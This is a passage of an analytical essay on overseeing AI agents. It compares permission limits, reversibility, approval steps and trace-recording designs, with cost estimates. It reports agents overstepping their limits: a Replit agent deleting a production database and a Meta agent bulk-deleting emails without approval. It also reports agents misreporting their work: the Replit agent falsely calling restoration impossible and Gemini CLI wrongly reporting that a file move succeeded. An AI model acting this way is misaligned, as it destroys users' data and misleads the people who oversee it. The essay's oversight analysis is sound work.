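If the premises are true, a record of the agent's beliefs adds little to safety. Partnership on AI comes close to stating the first premise when it writes that an agent's real-time actions directly cause incidents. It recommends the strongest controls for high-stakes or irreversible actions and for agents with broad powers.

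PocketOS is a good case for the sceptic, because finding out exactly what the agent believed would have taken longer than adding two controls and protected less. An access token that could only manage web domains would have stopped the deletion, whether the agent had mistaken one storage volume for another or had overreached. A recovery period for deletions would have made the mistake easy to undo. Both controls would also protect against different mistakes that later agents might make.

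But PocketOS also shows that the second premise depends on what people believe. The company thought its token had narrow permissions, so it saw no need for a further limit. The most useful record would have been a list of what each credential could do, which has nothing to do with the agent's beliefs.

Reversibility can fail for a similar reason. Vanlightly's *Remediation* describes how an agent from the coding company Replit deleted the production database of Jason Lemkin, an entrepreneur. The agent told Lemkin that restoring the data was impossible, but he tried anyway and got it back. If he had believed the agent, a reversible deletion might have become permanent.

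Amazon is a harder case for the sceptic because an engineer took the harmful action after an AI tool gave bad advice, so there was no agent action to block. Vanlightly notes more generally that even an agent that only gathers information can lead people or other software to do harm. The sceptic can reply that Amazon could limit its engineers' actions too, and Amazon says that its systems allowed the error to spread too widely. Such a limit would have reduced the damage, but it would not have corrected the wiki, so the next engineer might have received the same advice.

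The refund agent is harder still, because paying refunds is its job. The shop can cap each payment, but a $250 cap would not stop a long series of late $100 refunds. If the shop had lengthened its returns window instead of shortening it, the agent would wrongly refuse customers who were entitled to a refund. Its only action would be to send a polite message, which no sensible list of dangerous actions would include.

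Confirmation works only if the approver knows something the agent doesn't. A clerk who also relies on version 3 will approve a refund on day 20. Suppose that 60 of 100 wrong refunds come from a policy that both the agent and the clerk rely on, and that the clerk catches 90% of the other 40, or 36 refunds. If the approval screen showed that a newer policy existed, the clerk could catch many of the remaining 64. So a record of what the agent relied on can improve confirmation as well as help explain failures afterwards.

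Approvers can also lose sight of the result when they see only one step at a time. Huang (2026), in *When AI Agents Fail, People Ask the Wrong Question About Why*, imagines an approval log with 47 "green lights" that doesn't show where the steps lead. Huang proposes that people approve an intended outcome first. That would help when the steps drift from the goal, but not when the agent and the approver are both wrong about what the goal requires.

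Huang also describes an incident that supports the sceptic. A researcher at Meta told an agent to suggest emails to delete but do nothing until she approved. The agent's memory system dropped the instruction, and the agent began deleting messages in bulk. A trace might show when the instruction disappeared, but denying the agent delete access would have prevented the accident.

The sceptic is right about rare and destructive actions, and a deployer with a limited budget should pay for narrow permissions and tested backups before it pays for investigations into an agent's beliefs. The argument is much weaker for advice and for routine actions that the agent has to take thousands of times. There, the harm comes from permitted behaviour based on bad information, and the deployer has to find that information to stop the harm.

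### Cheaper designs

A deployer can choose an option between full review and no records. The estimates below assume the small deployer's 1,000 runs a month and again use illustrative inputs and a wage of $40 an hour.

| Design | Monthly cost | What it would find in the refund case | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document versions for every run | $200 to maintain the register | Version 3, from its first use after 1 June | The guess about the approval limit; old pages that nobody has replaced |
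| Full records only before high-stakes actions, with 50 such runs and four flags | $27 for review | The guess about the limit, if the agent lists it | Many small errors |
| A random sample of 50 runs | $333 for review | Version 3, if reviewers have the current policy | Most rare errors |
| Review after complaints, with five cases at 30 minutes each | $100 for review | Probably nothing, because the customer got the money | Errors that please customers or go unnoticed |

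Document versioning is the best value if outdated documents are a real risk, because software can make the comparison for every run.

A rule that requires full records before irreversible actions may cover almost every run of the refund agent, because nearly all of them end in a financial transaction or a sent message, and Partnership on AI counts both as irreversible. The shop would need a second condition based on the stakes, such as a payment above $250. The shop should calculate the total payment in software rather than leave it to the agent, which on 21 June would have applied the threshold to each item and skipped the record.

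Random samples are poor at finding rare errors. If 1% of runs contain an error, a sample of 50 runs has about a 39% chance of including one. If 0.1% do, the chance is about 5%. But random sampling is the only one of these designs that can estimate how common errors are in all runs, including kinds of error that nobody thought to look for. A deployer could start with random sampling for a few months and use the result to decide whether a detector is worth buying.

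Review after complaints needs little staff time, but the deployer must have saved the trace before the complaint arrives. It can also miss errors that benefit the customer. A customer who was wrongly refused a refund will probably write in, while one who received $480 too easily will not. The test of TRACE avoided this problem because a user had expressed dissatisfaction in all 60 faulty traces.

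Recording can also be temporary. *The Safety Action Feedback and Engagement (SAFE) Loop* describes a hospital programme in which staff focus on reporting a chosen type of event for a set period. The shop could spend one month reviewing every refund near the approval limit, then rewrite the rule if necessary and move on to another problem.

Another option is to analyze many traces together occasionally. *Insights Generator* (2026) tested five systems that looked for patterns across a collection of runs, and their average cost per analysis ranged from $5 to $44. A shop could afford that every month, though somebody would still have to check the patterns.

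In some cases, having the agent check its work is more worthwhile than keeping any record. *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions* (2026) classifies 75% of failures by text-based browser agents as "belief failures". These agents usually stopped before the task was done, so the paper suggests having them reread the website before they finish. This only helps if the agent looks in the right place. Vanlightly reports that Gemini CLI checked after moving the user's files, but it listed the folder they had come from, found it empty and concluded that the move had worked.
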